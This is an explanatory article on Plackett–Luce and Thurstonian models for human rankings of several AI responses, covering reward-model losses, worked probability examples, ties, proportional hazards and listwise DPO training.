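# Plackett–Luce and Thurstonian models for human rankings of several AI responses

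## Ranking several responses, and the idea of noisy utility

The Plackett–Luce model and the Thurstonian ranking models are statistical models that give a probability to every order in which a person might rank a set of items. They assume that each item has a definite value, which the person perceives with some random error. Psychologists and statisticians devised them in the twentieth century. These models matter to artificial intelligence because some developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have people rank several answers to the same request, and then train on those rankings.

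The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on a reward model. This is a program that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, the reward r(x, y), which should be higher the more people would like the response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers usually build one, by adding a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single score instead of the next word. The reward model then scores responses in place of human judges. The language model being trained generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. This can go on for thousands of batches, far more text than any team of people could read.

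Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the reward model learns its scores from human judgements. People can look at two answers and say which they prefer, and Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Some projects also collect ratings, say from 1 to 5, but common practice is to train on relative judgements. An answer preferred in a comparison is only better than the alternatives shown, and may still be wrong. Comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of the reward, because adding the same constant to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged.

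### What InstructGPT collected, and what it fitted

The best-known example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and a predecessor of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts, most from customers of OpenAI's API and the rest from the contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked K = 4 to 9 responses from best to worst. Contractors could mark ties, and training ignored the tied pairs.

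Annotators saw this many responses at once to speed up data collection. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. Judging those 36 pairs one at a time would mean looking at 72 responses, counting repeats, instead of nine. Over the whole dataset, 33,000 prompts yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before accounting for ties.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and that a separate group, who had produced none of it, agreed 77.3% of the time. They call these rates quite high given the difficulty of the task, and the rates are close to the roughly 73% agreement among researchers in earlier work on summaries. Still, the training contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of their judgements, and any method that learns from such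 judgements needs some account of why people disagree.

InstructGPT's account sits inside its loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the reward model's adjustable parameters, D is the dataset of comparisons, y_w is the response the annotator ranked higher in a pair, and y_l is the other response. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, so the difference between two rewards is the log odds that a person will prefer one response to the other. The formula makes most sense as the split-pair loss, which sums over all the pairs in one ranking, divides by the number of pairs, and then averages over prompts, so that a prompt with nine responses counts no more than a prompt with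 four.

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses and the reward model gives them, in that order, the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. Three of the six pairs have a gap of 1, two have a gap of 2 and one has a gap of 3. The corresponding values of −log σ are 0.313, 0.127 and 0.049, so the loss is (3 × 0.313 + 2 × 0.127 + 0.049)/6, or about 0.21. If the annotator had swapped the top two, one gap of 1 would become −1 and the loss would rise to about 0.37.

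The reward model trained on all K(K−1)/2 pairs of a prompt's K responses together. Shuffling the pairs into the dataset separately made the model overfit, because pairs from one ranking share responses. Lambert describes these pairs as highly correlated. Keeping them together also saves computation, because the model scores each response once and reuses the score.

InstructGPT collected rankings but did not fit a Plackett–Luce ranking likelihood. Its loss treats a ranking of four responses as six independent comparisons. Six comparisons can come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those correspond to an order. The other 40 contain a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, yet the pairwise loss still assigns cycles some probability. Whether this harms the learned rewards depends on what the pairs are supposed to estimate. A full-ranking likelihood assigns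 probability only to the 24 orders. The two losses are the same when there are only two responses. Lambert lists the Plackett–Luce version as a separate loss function, which the developers of the Starling models used.

### How common rankings are now

Response sets as large as InstructGPT's look unusual today. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback behind language models as often pairwise, and new datasets still use that format. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of candidates at four or fewer. Its own dataset, Community Alignment, has 3,603 annotators in five countries and 233,319 comparisons, in each of which the annotator picks one favourite out of four. These are top-choice data, so they don't show how the other three responses compare. Researchers can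 still extract some pairs, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) did when it turned 3,144 English-language choice sets from Community Alignment into 9,432 pairs, three for each set. *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, has up to five responses per prompt, but its annotators rate each one for relevance and fluency and then select a single favourite.

Researchers still sometimes collect full rankings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models side by side and rank them in each of four kinds of conversation. These participants ranked whole conversations, whereas InstructGPT's annotators ranked single answers. It is less clear what the leading companies collect for their own models. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and reports that the balance between judgements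 by humans and by other AI systems in the latest models is unknown.

### Reward plus error

A random utility model explains disagreement in the simplest way available. For each response i in the set, the annotator experiences a utility

$$u_i = r_i + e_i$$

where r_i is short for r(x, y_i), the reward, and e_i is a random error. The annotator then sorts the responses by utility. If the ranking puts response 3 first, then 1, then 2, it records the event u_3 > u_1 > u_2 and nothing else. The utilities themselves stay hidden, and so do the distances between them.

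The error covers everything other than the reward that affects a judgement, such as a skimmed paragraph, a passing mood, or a difference in taste between two annotators. Some of it appears even when the same person judges the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but reward plus error predicts this pattern, since a fixed amount of noise overturns a small gap more often than a large one.

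To get probabilities out of the model, one has to choose a distribution for the errors. One choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the probability that e falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Write w_i for e^(r_i). The probability that u_i falls below t is then exp(−w_i e^(−t)). If the errors are independent, response i beats response j whenever u_i lands at some value t and u_j lands below it, and adding this up over all t gives

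$$P(u_i > u_j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w_i e^{-t} \exp\big(-(w_i + w_j)\,e^{-t}\big)\,dt = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model and the probability used in InstructGPT's loss. Adding more responses changes only the sum in the exponent, so the probability that i is the best of K is w_i divided by the sum of all the w's. This formula is known as the multinomial logit in statistics and the softmax in machine learning. The Plackett–Luce model applies it repeatedly to the responses that remain after each pick.

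The other classic choice is the normal distribution. The difference between two normal errors is itself normal, so

$$P(u_i > u_j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{s_{ij}}\right), \qquad s_{ij}^2 = s_i^2 + s_j^2 - 2\rho_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, s_i and s_j are the standard deviations of the two errors, and ρ_ij is their correlation. This is the probit family. The correlation has a concrete meaning: if two responses rest on the same factual claim and the annotator happens to doubt it, both utilities drop together. Setting every correlation to zero and every standard deviation to the same s gives Case V, where s_ij is simply s√2. For three or more responses, a ranking probability under normal errors is an integral over several dimensions.

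An argument by Thompson and Singh (1967), retold by Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, supports both error distributions without deciding between them. It assumes that an impression arises from a large number of small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the result is close to normal. If it registers only the strongest, the result follows an extreme-value distribution, which for most ordinary stimuli is the Gumbel. A reader of a chatbot's answer might do either, forming an overall impression or judging by the one thing that stands out.

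Both models are much older than RLHF. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his "law of comparative judgment" in 1927, with normal errors and five special cases, including Case V. He applied it to the heaviness of weights and the quality of handwriting, and soon afterwards to attitudes towards subjects such as capital punishment. At about the same time, Ernst Zermelo developed what is now called the Bradley–Terry model to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing one item over another should not depend on what other items are available. The extension to whole rankings is called Plackett–Luce after Luce and R. L. Plackett, who published a paper on the analysis of permutations in 1975. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) credits John Yellott's 1977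 work with studying how Luce's and Thurstone's models are related.

### Why a single pair cannot tell them apart

The units of the reward are arbitrary, so we have to put the two curves on the same scale to compare them fairly. With s_ij = 1.702 in the probit formula, they are nearly identical.

| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins, Gumbel errors | Same, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
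| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% |

The two curves never differ by as much as one percentage point, though the ratio between their upset probabilities grows in the tails. At a gap of 6, Gumbel errors produce an upset about once in 400 comparisons and normal errors about once in 4,700, but it would take thousands of judgements on very lopsided pairs to notice the difference. Ordinary data probably involve much smaller gaps. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same gap and annotators' errors were independent, that rate would mean each annotator had about an 84% chance of picking the better response. This corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6, well inside the range where the curves nearly coincide. The conversion is only rough, because real response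 sets mix near-ties with obvious cases. Hamilton and colleagues also report that the two models usually give very similar results when fitted to pairs.

Comparisons of a single pair can't distinguish the two models. They only let us estimate the probability that A beats B, and either model can match any value of it by adjusting the reward gap. They can't reveal the correlation between the errors either, because it only changes s_ij, and a smaller s_ij has the same effect on that probability as a larger gap.

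With a third response, the two models' predictions differ slightly even if people only judge pairs. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, Gumbel errors imply that A beats C 94.1% of the time, and Case V implies 95.4%. The predictions can differ more when people rank all three together, because only then is there a joint distribution over orders to predict. Three responses have six possible orders, and so five free probabilities, but the rewards supply only two differences. The assumption about the errors has to determine the rest. With four responses there are 24 orders and three reward differences; with nine, there are 362,880 orders and eight differences. Correlations between errors also start to show in the data, because errors that two responses share and the third does not make some orders more common and others rarer.

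*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) found that two Thurstone models with different error distributions can differ significantly in what can be inferred about their parameters from the data. An older view, which it attributes to a 1992 paper by Hal Stern, was that the exact error distribution matters little in applications. The 2017 framework covers comparisons among more than two items, which may partly explain why the two papers disagree.

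## The Plackett–Luce likelihood

In the Plackett–Luce model, the annotator picks the best response with the softmax probability, sets it aside, and repeats until only one is left. Let r_(k) be the reward of the response that ends up in place k, and let w_(k) = e^(r_(k)) be its weight. The probability of the whole order is then

$$P\big(y_{(1)} \succ y_{(2)} \succ \dots \succ y_{(K)}\big) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_{(k)}}{w_{(k)} + w_{(k+1)} + \dots + w_{(K)}}$$

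The last factor always equals 1 because only one response remains. With two responses, the product reduces to w_(1)/(w_(1) + w_(2)), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

Luce's axiom yields the softmax for a single pick, but a ranking needs a further assumption. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking as a sequence of independent choices, in which the annotator picks second place as if the winner had never been in the response set. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) lists this as a condition separate from Luce's axiom. Real annotators may well break it. For example, someone who has just ranked a thorough answer first might judge the others by how far they fall short of it.

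Take three responses A, B and C with weights 4, 2 and 1, which correspond to rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

| Order | Calculation | Probability | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21 | 38.1% |
| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 4/21 | 19.0% |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 8/35 | 22.9% |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 2/35 | 5.7% |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 4/6 | 2/21 | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 2/6 | 1/21 | 4.8% |

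The six probabilities add up to 1. A finishes above B in three of the orders, whose probabilities sum to 8/21 + 4/21 + 2/21 = 2/3. This equals 4/(4 + 2), the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B when only those two are compared. With any weights, the model gives an ordering of any subset of the responses the same probability whether or not the other responses are included. Han and Xu call this property internal consistency. If the model is right, a developer can therefore mix rankings of four responses with rankings of nine and estimate the same rewards from both.

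### The same product from Gumbel errors

The formula also holds if the annotator, instead of working from the top down, forms all the utilities at once, with independent Gumbel errors, and then sorts the responses by utility.

As in the case of two responses, u_i falls below t with probability exp(−w_i e^(−t)). Because the errors are independent, the probability that every utility in a set S falls below t is the product of these terms, exp(−W e^(−t)), where W is the sum of the weights in S. This is the same expression as for a single response with weight W. So the highest utility in S is also a Gumbel variable, and it beats responses outside S with the same probability as that single response would. Normal errors don't have this property, because the maximum of several normal variables isn't normal.

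*Learning from Aggregate Observations* (2020) uses this maximum property to factor the ranking probability for three items. In the example, B and C together are equivalent to a single item of weight 3, so A ranks above both with probability 4/7. B ranks above C with probability 2/3. These probabilities can be multiplied because, with Gumbel errors, the order of B and C is independent of the higher of their two scores.

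For longer rankings, suppose the annotator's favourite had utility t. All the remaining responses, with total weight W, must then lie below t, and the chance that response j is the best of them is

$$\frac{\int_{-\infty}^{t} w_j e^{-s} \exp\big(-W e^{-s}\big)\,ds}{\exp\big(-W e^{-t}\big)} = \frac{w_j}{W}$$

The t cancels, so however good the favourite was, j takes second place with the plain softmax probability. The same argument applies to third place and so on. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, state the result for the top k places as well as for full orders.

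The same answer can be derived without calculus by using lottery tickets. Suppose response A has four tickets, B has two and C has one. Each ticket carries an independent random number, and a response's utility is the highest number on its tickets. Each of the seven tickets is equally likely to have the highest number, so A comes first with probability 4/7. The other three tickets are still in random order once A's are removed, so B comes next with probability 2/3. If the numbers are standard Gumbel draws, this is exactly the random utility model, because the highest of four draws has the same distribution as one draw shifted up by log 4. The argument works for numbers from any continuous distribution, but the Gumbel is special because having more tickets amounts to adding a constant to the utility.

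This equivalence also gives a quick way to simulate rankings. *PLR* (2026) uses it to search for a good order for the examples in a language model's prompt. The method draws a random number v between 0 and 1 for each item, adds −log(−log v) to the item's reward, and sorts the items by the total, highest first. If the draws for A, B and C are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.60, their utilities are 1.20, 2.19 and 0.67, and the simulated annotator ranks B first, then A, then C.

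### The log-likelihood and its gradient

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[\, r_{(k)} - \log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{(j)}} \Big]$$

The training loss is −ℓ, averaged over prompts. If response i finished in place ρ(i), the derivative with respect to its reward is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_i} = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{\rho(i)} \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \ge k} w_{(j)}}$$

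The 1 appears because the annotator picks response i exactly once. The sum adds the probabilities of picking i at every stage where it was still available. For the order A, B, C in the example, the derivatives are 3/7 for A, 1/21 for B and −10/21 for C, so a training step raises A's score, raises B's slightly and lowers C's. The derivatives for the unlikely order C, B, A are larger in magnitude, at 6/7 for C, 8/21 for B and −26/21 for A. Han and Xu show that at the maximum of the likelihood, each item's derivatives average to zero over all the rankings that include it.

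The top response's derivative cannot exceed 1, while the bottom response's can approach −(K−1), or −8 for nine responses, because the annotator passed it over at every stage. This asymmetry arises because the model builds rankings from the top down. A model that built them from the bottom up would generally give different probabilities.

Each term of the log-likelihood is a reward minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The reward is linear and the log-sum-exp is convex, so the log-likelihood is concave in the rewards and any local maximum is also a global one. It need not be concave in a neural network's parameters, because the rewards aren't a linear function of them, and the loss can have many local minima. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that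 the reward is a linear function of known features, as if a developer trained only the network's last layer.

The log-likelihood is concave, but its maximum isn't unique because, as with pairwise comparisons, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts, since each ranking compares only answers to the same prompt. Statisticians choose one solution by convention. Han and Xu make the rewards sum to zero, and Turner and colleagues make the weights sum to one. So if a reward model gives one answer a score of 3 and an answer to a different prompt a score of 2, the rankings alone don't show that the first answer is better.

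The maximum-likelihood estimates can also be infinite. Turner and colleagues explain that, without ties, the estimates are finite only if every item has a chain of wins and a chain of losses connecting it to every other item. In their example, the 2002 NASCAR season, four drivers came last in every race they entered, so the likelihood keeps rising as those drivers' estimates fall towards minus infinity. The software by Turner and colleagues avoids this by adding fictional wins and losses against an imaginary competitor, which pulls all the estimates slightly closer together.

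Response sets have this problem in an extreme form. A prompt usually has one ranking, in which the top response never loses and the bottom one never wins. If each response had its own free reward parameter, maximizing the likelihood would push the rewards infinitely far apart. A reward model's scores stay closer together mostly because one network has to score all the responses to all the prompts, and because developers usually train it for only one pass through the data.

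The formula adds almost no computation to training. A program can build up the denominators from last place to first, adding one exponential at a time, so nine responses need eight additions and eight logarithms. The nine rewards take far more computation, since each requires running a network with billions of parameters over a full response. With no network involved, Turner and colleagues fitted the model to 5,000 rankings of ten items in 1.4 seconds. Exact standard errors are harder to compute. Han and Xu's formula for them sums over possible orders, and they found that it required too much computation for races with 14 horses.

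### Partial rankings and ties

An annotator with nine responses may rank the best three and leave the rest unranked. The likelihood then keeps only the first three factors, with the unranked responses still in every denominator. If the annotator picks only the best response, the result is top-choice data. In the example, B comes first with probability 2/7, the sum of the probabilities of the two orders that begin with B. A response the annotator never saw belongs in none of the denominators, so if C was never shown, the probability of A over B is 2/3. Turner and colleagues found that most software for the model handled either unranked responses or unseen ones, but not both.

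The probability of a tie depends on what the tie means. If the annotator has a strict order in mind but can't or won't express it, we add the probabilities of all the strict orders that fit the tie. Ranking A first with B and C tied then has probability 8/21 + 4/21 = 4/7, the same as picking only A as the best. A tie between A and B above C has probability 8/21 + 8/35, or about 61%.

Alternatively, the tie may mean that the person judged two responses equally good. Turner and colleagues handle this case with an extended model that treats a tied pair as one more item that could take each place. The pair's weight is the geometric mean of the two items' weights, multiplied by a factor δ estimated from the data. When two equally good items are compared, they tie with probability δ/(2 + δ). In a taste test of six brands of chocolate pudding, where people compared two at a time, δ was estimated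 at 0.75, which means that evenly matched puddings tied about 27% of the time. InstructGPT's developers instead discarded tied pairs, which is easy to do with a pairwise loss.

### Rankings as races

Statisticians arrive at the same formula when they study survival times. If u_i are the Gumbel utilities and T_i = e^(−u_i), then the probability that T_i exceeds s is exp(−w_i s). T_i is therefore a waiting time with a constant hazard w_i, where the hazard is the rate at which the event happens to those still waiting. The response with the highest utility has the shortest waiting time, so ranking the responses from best to worst puts them in order of increasing waiting time.

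In the Cox proportional hazards model, which David Cox published in 1972, item i has hazard w_i λ_0(s), where λ_0 can vary over time but is the same for every item. Speeding up or slowing down time for all items doesn't change the order in which they finish, so the probability of that order doesn't depend on λ_0 and equals the Plackett–Luce product. In survival studies, the patients still alive correspond to the responses still unranked.

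In *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, Nagpal (2025) applied this connection to reward models and DPO, and described it as relatively little known. Statisticians have used it for decades. Turner and colleagues credit Allison and Christakis with showing in 1994 that software for the Cox model can fit rankings. Nagpal's term "utility" can be confusing, because the paper's likelihood ranks the smallest value first, as survival analysis does. These utilities are waiting times, so lower is better.

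Nagpal points out that the proportional hazards assumption rules out polarising responses, which are more likely than a bland one both to delight people and to appal them. In terms of utilities, the assumption means that the chance of response i falling below any given level is F^(w_i), where F is the same curve for all responses. Two such curves never cross, so a response with a higher reward is more likely than its rival to exceed any given level, whether low or high.

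Suppose half the annotators rank a polarising response P first, the other half rank it last, and there is no systematic preference between two bland responses, M and N. P then wins half its comparisons with each of them. The best-fitting Plackett–Luce model gives P a weight of 0.78 and the others a weight of 1. It predicts that P comes first 28% of the time, second 32% and last 40%, but the true figures are 50%, 0% and 50%. It also predicts that M beats P 56% of the time. The model cannot represent disagreement between groups, so it wrongly rates P as slightly worse than average.

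Nagpal illustrates the violation with a diagram and expects real annotations on polarising subjects to cause it, but didn't measure how often it happens or how much harm it does. Proportional hazards is also a stricter condition than having curves that don't cross. Under Case V, the curves for two responses never cross, but their hazards aren't proportional.

One remedy is a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, in which each component has its own rewards and represents one group of annotators. In the example above, two components would be enough. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits such mixtures to ranked responses by alternately estimating the probability that each ranking came from each component and refitting the components with those probabilities as weights. The rewards again require the most computation, since k components and m responses require km runs of a full model at every iteration. *MoPLEx* therefore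 runs the model on only a random sample of the responses and estimates the other rewards with a first-order approximation. The approximation error stayed small in tests on models with up to 34 billion parameters.

### Training language models on the likelihood

The simplest use is to train a reward model with −ℓ instead of InstructGPT's split-pair loss. Zhu and colleagues call this the K-wise maximum likelihood estimator. They prove that if people rank by Plackett–Luce and the reward is linear in known features, the estimate converges to the true reward at the usual statistical rate, so halving the error bound takes about four times as many rankings. Splitting each ranking into pairs also gives an estimate that converges, but less efficiently.

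Zhu and colleagues' guarantee measures error in the directions that the data cover. Training may push a language model toward responses unlike any that people ranked, where the estimated reward can be badly wrong. They construct cases with pairwise comparisons in which always choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however much data there is. Discounting the rewards of poorly covered responses fixes those cases. No choice of ranking likelihood removes this problem, because it comes from which responses people ranked.

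The estimator's best-known application is the Starling reward model. In *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues describe training it from Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's open chat model, with the K-wise loss on a dataset called Nectar. The preferences in Nectar come from GPT-4, and the developers warn that their model probably shares GPT-4's preferences, including one for longer answers. Starling shows that the loss works at this scale, but because its training preferences didn't come from people, it is not evidence about how well Plackett–Luce describes human rankings.

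Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the rankings themselves. It relies on a result about the usual reinforcement learning objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drifting away from a reference model π_ref, with a coefficient β for the strength of the penalty. For the language model π that does best on this objective,

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

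The term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and Plackett–Luce ignores such constants. As *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) puts it, the term cancels at every stage of the product. Substituting the rest gives a loss that depends only on probabilities the language model can calculate:

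$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -E\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{v_{(k)}}{\sum_{j \ge k} v_{(j)}}\right], \qquad v_{(k)} = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{(k)} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{(k)} \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The weight of a response is now the factor by which training has changed its probability, raised to the power β. With β = 0.1, a common setting, A has four times the weight of C when A's factor is about a million times C's. If A is 300 tokens long and C's probability hasn't changed, each of A's tokens has to become only about 5% more likely on average.

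*Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies this loss to ranked video captions. *STAIF* (2026) trains models to follow complex instructions using only the first factor of the product, which compares one good response with several bad ones. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) uses one maximum likelihood framework to fit choice models to both top choices and rankings of the top few places. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* accounts for possible mistakes in rankings by also training on the order that would make the loss largest. That order always runs from the lowest current score to the highest, just as C, B, A is the least likely order in the table, so there is no need to search all K! orders.

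The ranked items can also be comparisons between responses. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) starts from ordinary pairwise comparisons and ranks them by how strong each preference seems to be. One sign of strength is speed, since people tend to decide faster when they have a clear favourite. Some annotators are quicker than others, so the method can compare response times only within one annotator's work. It scores each comparison by the gap between the winner's reward and the loser's, and adds an artificial last item with a score of 0. The Plackett–Luce loss then pushes all the gaps above zero and makes the faster decisions correspond to the larger gaps. With a single comparison in the list, the probability is e^s/(e^s + 1) for a gap of s, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

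In simulations with artificial response times, Kaufmann and colleagues needed only 61–83% as much data to match the performance of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A control with shuffled response times indicated that the improvement came from the information in the times, not from the change of loss. Human response times could be noisier than simulated ones, and the team's language experiments used agreement between annotators to gauge preference strength instead.

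Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, use the Plackett–Luce loss to combine several imperfect reward models, whose scores are easy to obtain, into a better one. They collect a small number of trusted rankings, learn a function of the scores that makes those rankings likely, and use it to steer a generative model in language generation and other tasks. When the scores leave out part of what the trusted judge cares about, the best predictor of the judge's reward is its average given those scores. The paper finds that minimizing the loss can produce a different function, and that collecting more rankings doesn't correct this.

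## The Thurstonian likelihood

In a Thurstonian ranking model, the annotator also sorts the responses by noisy utility, but the errors follow a joint normal distribution:

$$u \sim N(r, \Sigma)$$

Here u is the list of K utilities, r is the list of rewards, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors. The diagonal of Σ holds the variances s_i², and the entry for responses i and j is ρ_ij s_i s_j. That entry is positive if an annotator who overrates one response tends to overrate the other.

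Under Plackett–Luce, the utility of the top-ranked response doesn't affect which response comes second, so the probability of a ranking is a product of one simple factor per pick. This independence fails with normal errors, so we have to compute the probability of the whole order at once.

### Turning an order into positive gaps

A ranking occurs exactly when each response has a higher utility than the one placed just below it. Write the gaps between neighbours as

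$$d_k = u_{(k)} - u_{(k+1)}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K-1$$

All K−1 gaps between adjacent responses in the ranking must be positive. Every other gap is a sum of these, as the gap between first and third place is d_1 + d_2, so it needs no separate check. With nine responses, this means checking eight gaps instead of all 36 pairs.

Differences of jointly normal variables are themselves jointly normal, so the gaps have a normal distribution with these means and covariances:

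$$m_k = r_{(k)} - r_{(k+1)}$$

$$C_{kl} = \Sigma_{(k)(l)} - \Sigma_{(k)(l+1)} - \Sigma_{(k+1)(l)} + \Sigma_{(k+1)(l+1)}$$

The probability of the ranking is the share of this distribution that lies where every gap is positive:

$$P\big(y_{(1)} \succ \dots \succ y_{(K)}\big) = \int_0^\infty \!\!\cdots\! \int_0^\infty \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(d-m)^\top C^{-1}(d-m)\big)}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^{K-1}\det C}}\; dd_1 \cdots dd_{K-1}$$

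In Case V, where the errors are independent with the same variance s², each gap has variance 2s². Neighbouring gaps have covariance −s², and all other pairs have covariance zero. The covariance is negative because neighbouring gaps share a response. For example, if an annotator overrates the response in second place, the gap above it shrinks and the gap below it grows.

*Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data* (Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, 2005) writes the same model with all K(K−1)/2 differences instead of K−1. The extra differences are sums of the others, so the model gives every cycle a probability of zero, unlike InstructGPT's pairwise loss. People who judge pairs one at a time sometimes produce cycles. To model such data, psychometricians follow a 1987 proposal by Yoshio Takane and add a separate random error to each pair. *Identification and Small Sample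 Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons* (Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández, 2007) describes this as the crucial step in extending the model to paired comparisons.

### Three responses in full

With three responses there are two gaps, and the integral is over a quarter of a plane. Let ρ, without subscripts, be the correlation between the two gaps:

$$\rho = \frac{C_{12}}{\sqrt{C_{11}\,C_{22}}}$$

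If the three rewards are equal, the integral has a closed form:

$$P = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

To see why, we can divide each gap by its standard deviation and write the results as z_1 = g_1 and z_2 = ρg_1 + √(1−ρ²) g_2, where g_1 and g_2 are independent standard normal variables. The point (g_1, g_2) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The points where z_1 > 0 and z_2 > 0 form a wedge with its tip at the origin and an angle of π/2 + arcsin ρ. The probability that both gaps are positive is this angle divided by 2π.

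If the gaps were uncorrelated, the probability would be 1/4. In Case V, ρ = −s²/(2s²) = −1/2, so arcsin ρ = −π/6. Dividing this by 2π gives −1/12, and the probability is 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6, as expected when all six orders are equally likely.

With unequal rewards there is no such simple formula, but standard software computes the two-dimensional integral to high accuracy. The table uses the three responses from the Plackett–Luce example, with rewards 1.39, 0.69 and 0, and sets s√2 = 1.702 to put the two models on the same scale.

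| Order | Plackett–Luce | Case V |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| A, C, B | 19.0% | 21.3% |
| B, A, C | 22.9% | 21.3% |
| B, C, A | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| C, A, B | 9.5% | 7.8% |
| C, B, A | 4.8% | 5.1% |

Case V gives the rankings A, C, B and B, A, C the same probability. Each ranking swaps one pair of neighbours in the reward order A, B, C, and the two pairs have the same reward gap. Because the normal curve is symmetric, a swap at the top of the ranking is as likely as one at the bottom. Plackett–Luce builds rankings from the top down and gives these two rankings different probabilities.

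The table also shows why the normal likelihood doesn't factor. Under Plackett–Luce, B beats C with probability 2/3 whether or not A came first. Under Case V, B beats C 65.8% of the time overall, but only 63.3% of the time when A came first.

### From Case V to a free covariance matrix

Thurstone's cases are restrictions on Σ. Case V has no free covariance parameters, since s only sets the unit of reward. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt fitted it to preference rankings of four career areas by 57 psychology students in Spain. With industrial psychology fixed at 0 and s at 1, the estimated means were 0.99 for clinical, 0.30 for educational and −1.01 for academic psychology. The model therefore predicts that a student prefers clinical to academic psychology with probability Φ(2.00/√2), or about 92%. More flexible versions didn't fit significantly better, though a sample of 57 gives little power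 to tell them apart.

Case III keeps the errors independent but lets each item have its own variance. This can change the probabilities of rankings without changing those of pairwise comparisons. Suppose three responses have equal rewards, but the error of response V has twice the standard deviation of the other two. V wins half its comparisons with each rival, but by the arcsine formula it comes first 39.8% of the time, second 20.5% and last 39.8%. Evans, Rivest and Stark (2018), in *Leading the Field*, prove that with independent normal errors and equal means, a more variable item is more likely to come first, for any number of items from three up. By symmetry, it is also more likely to come last. They use the result to explain why small schools, whose average scores vary more, are so common among both the best and the worst.

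Unlike Plackett–Luce, Case III can therefore model the polarising response that half the annotators rank first and half rank last. If the standard deviation of its error is ten times that of the others, it comes second only 4.5% of the time, and this percentage falls towards zero as the ratio grows.

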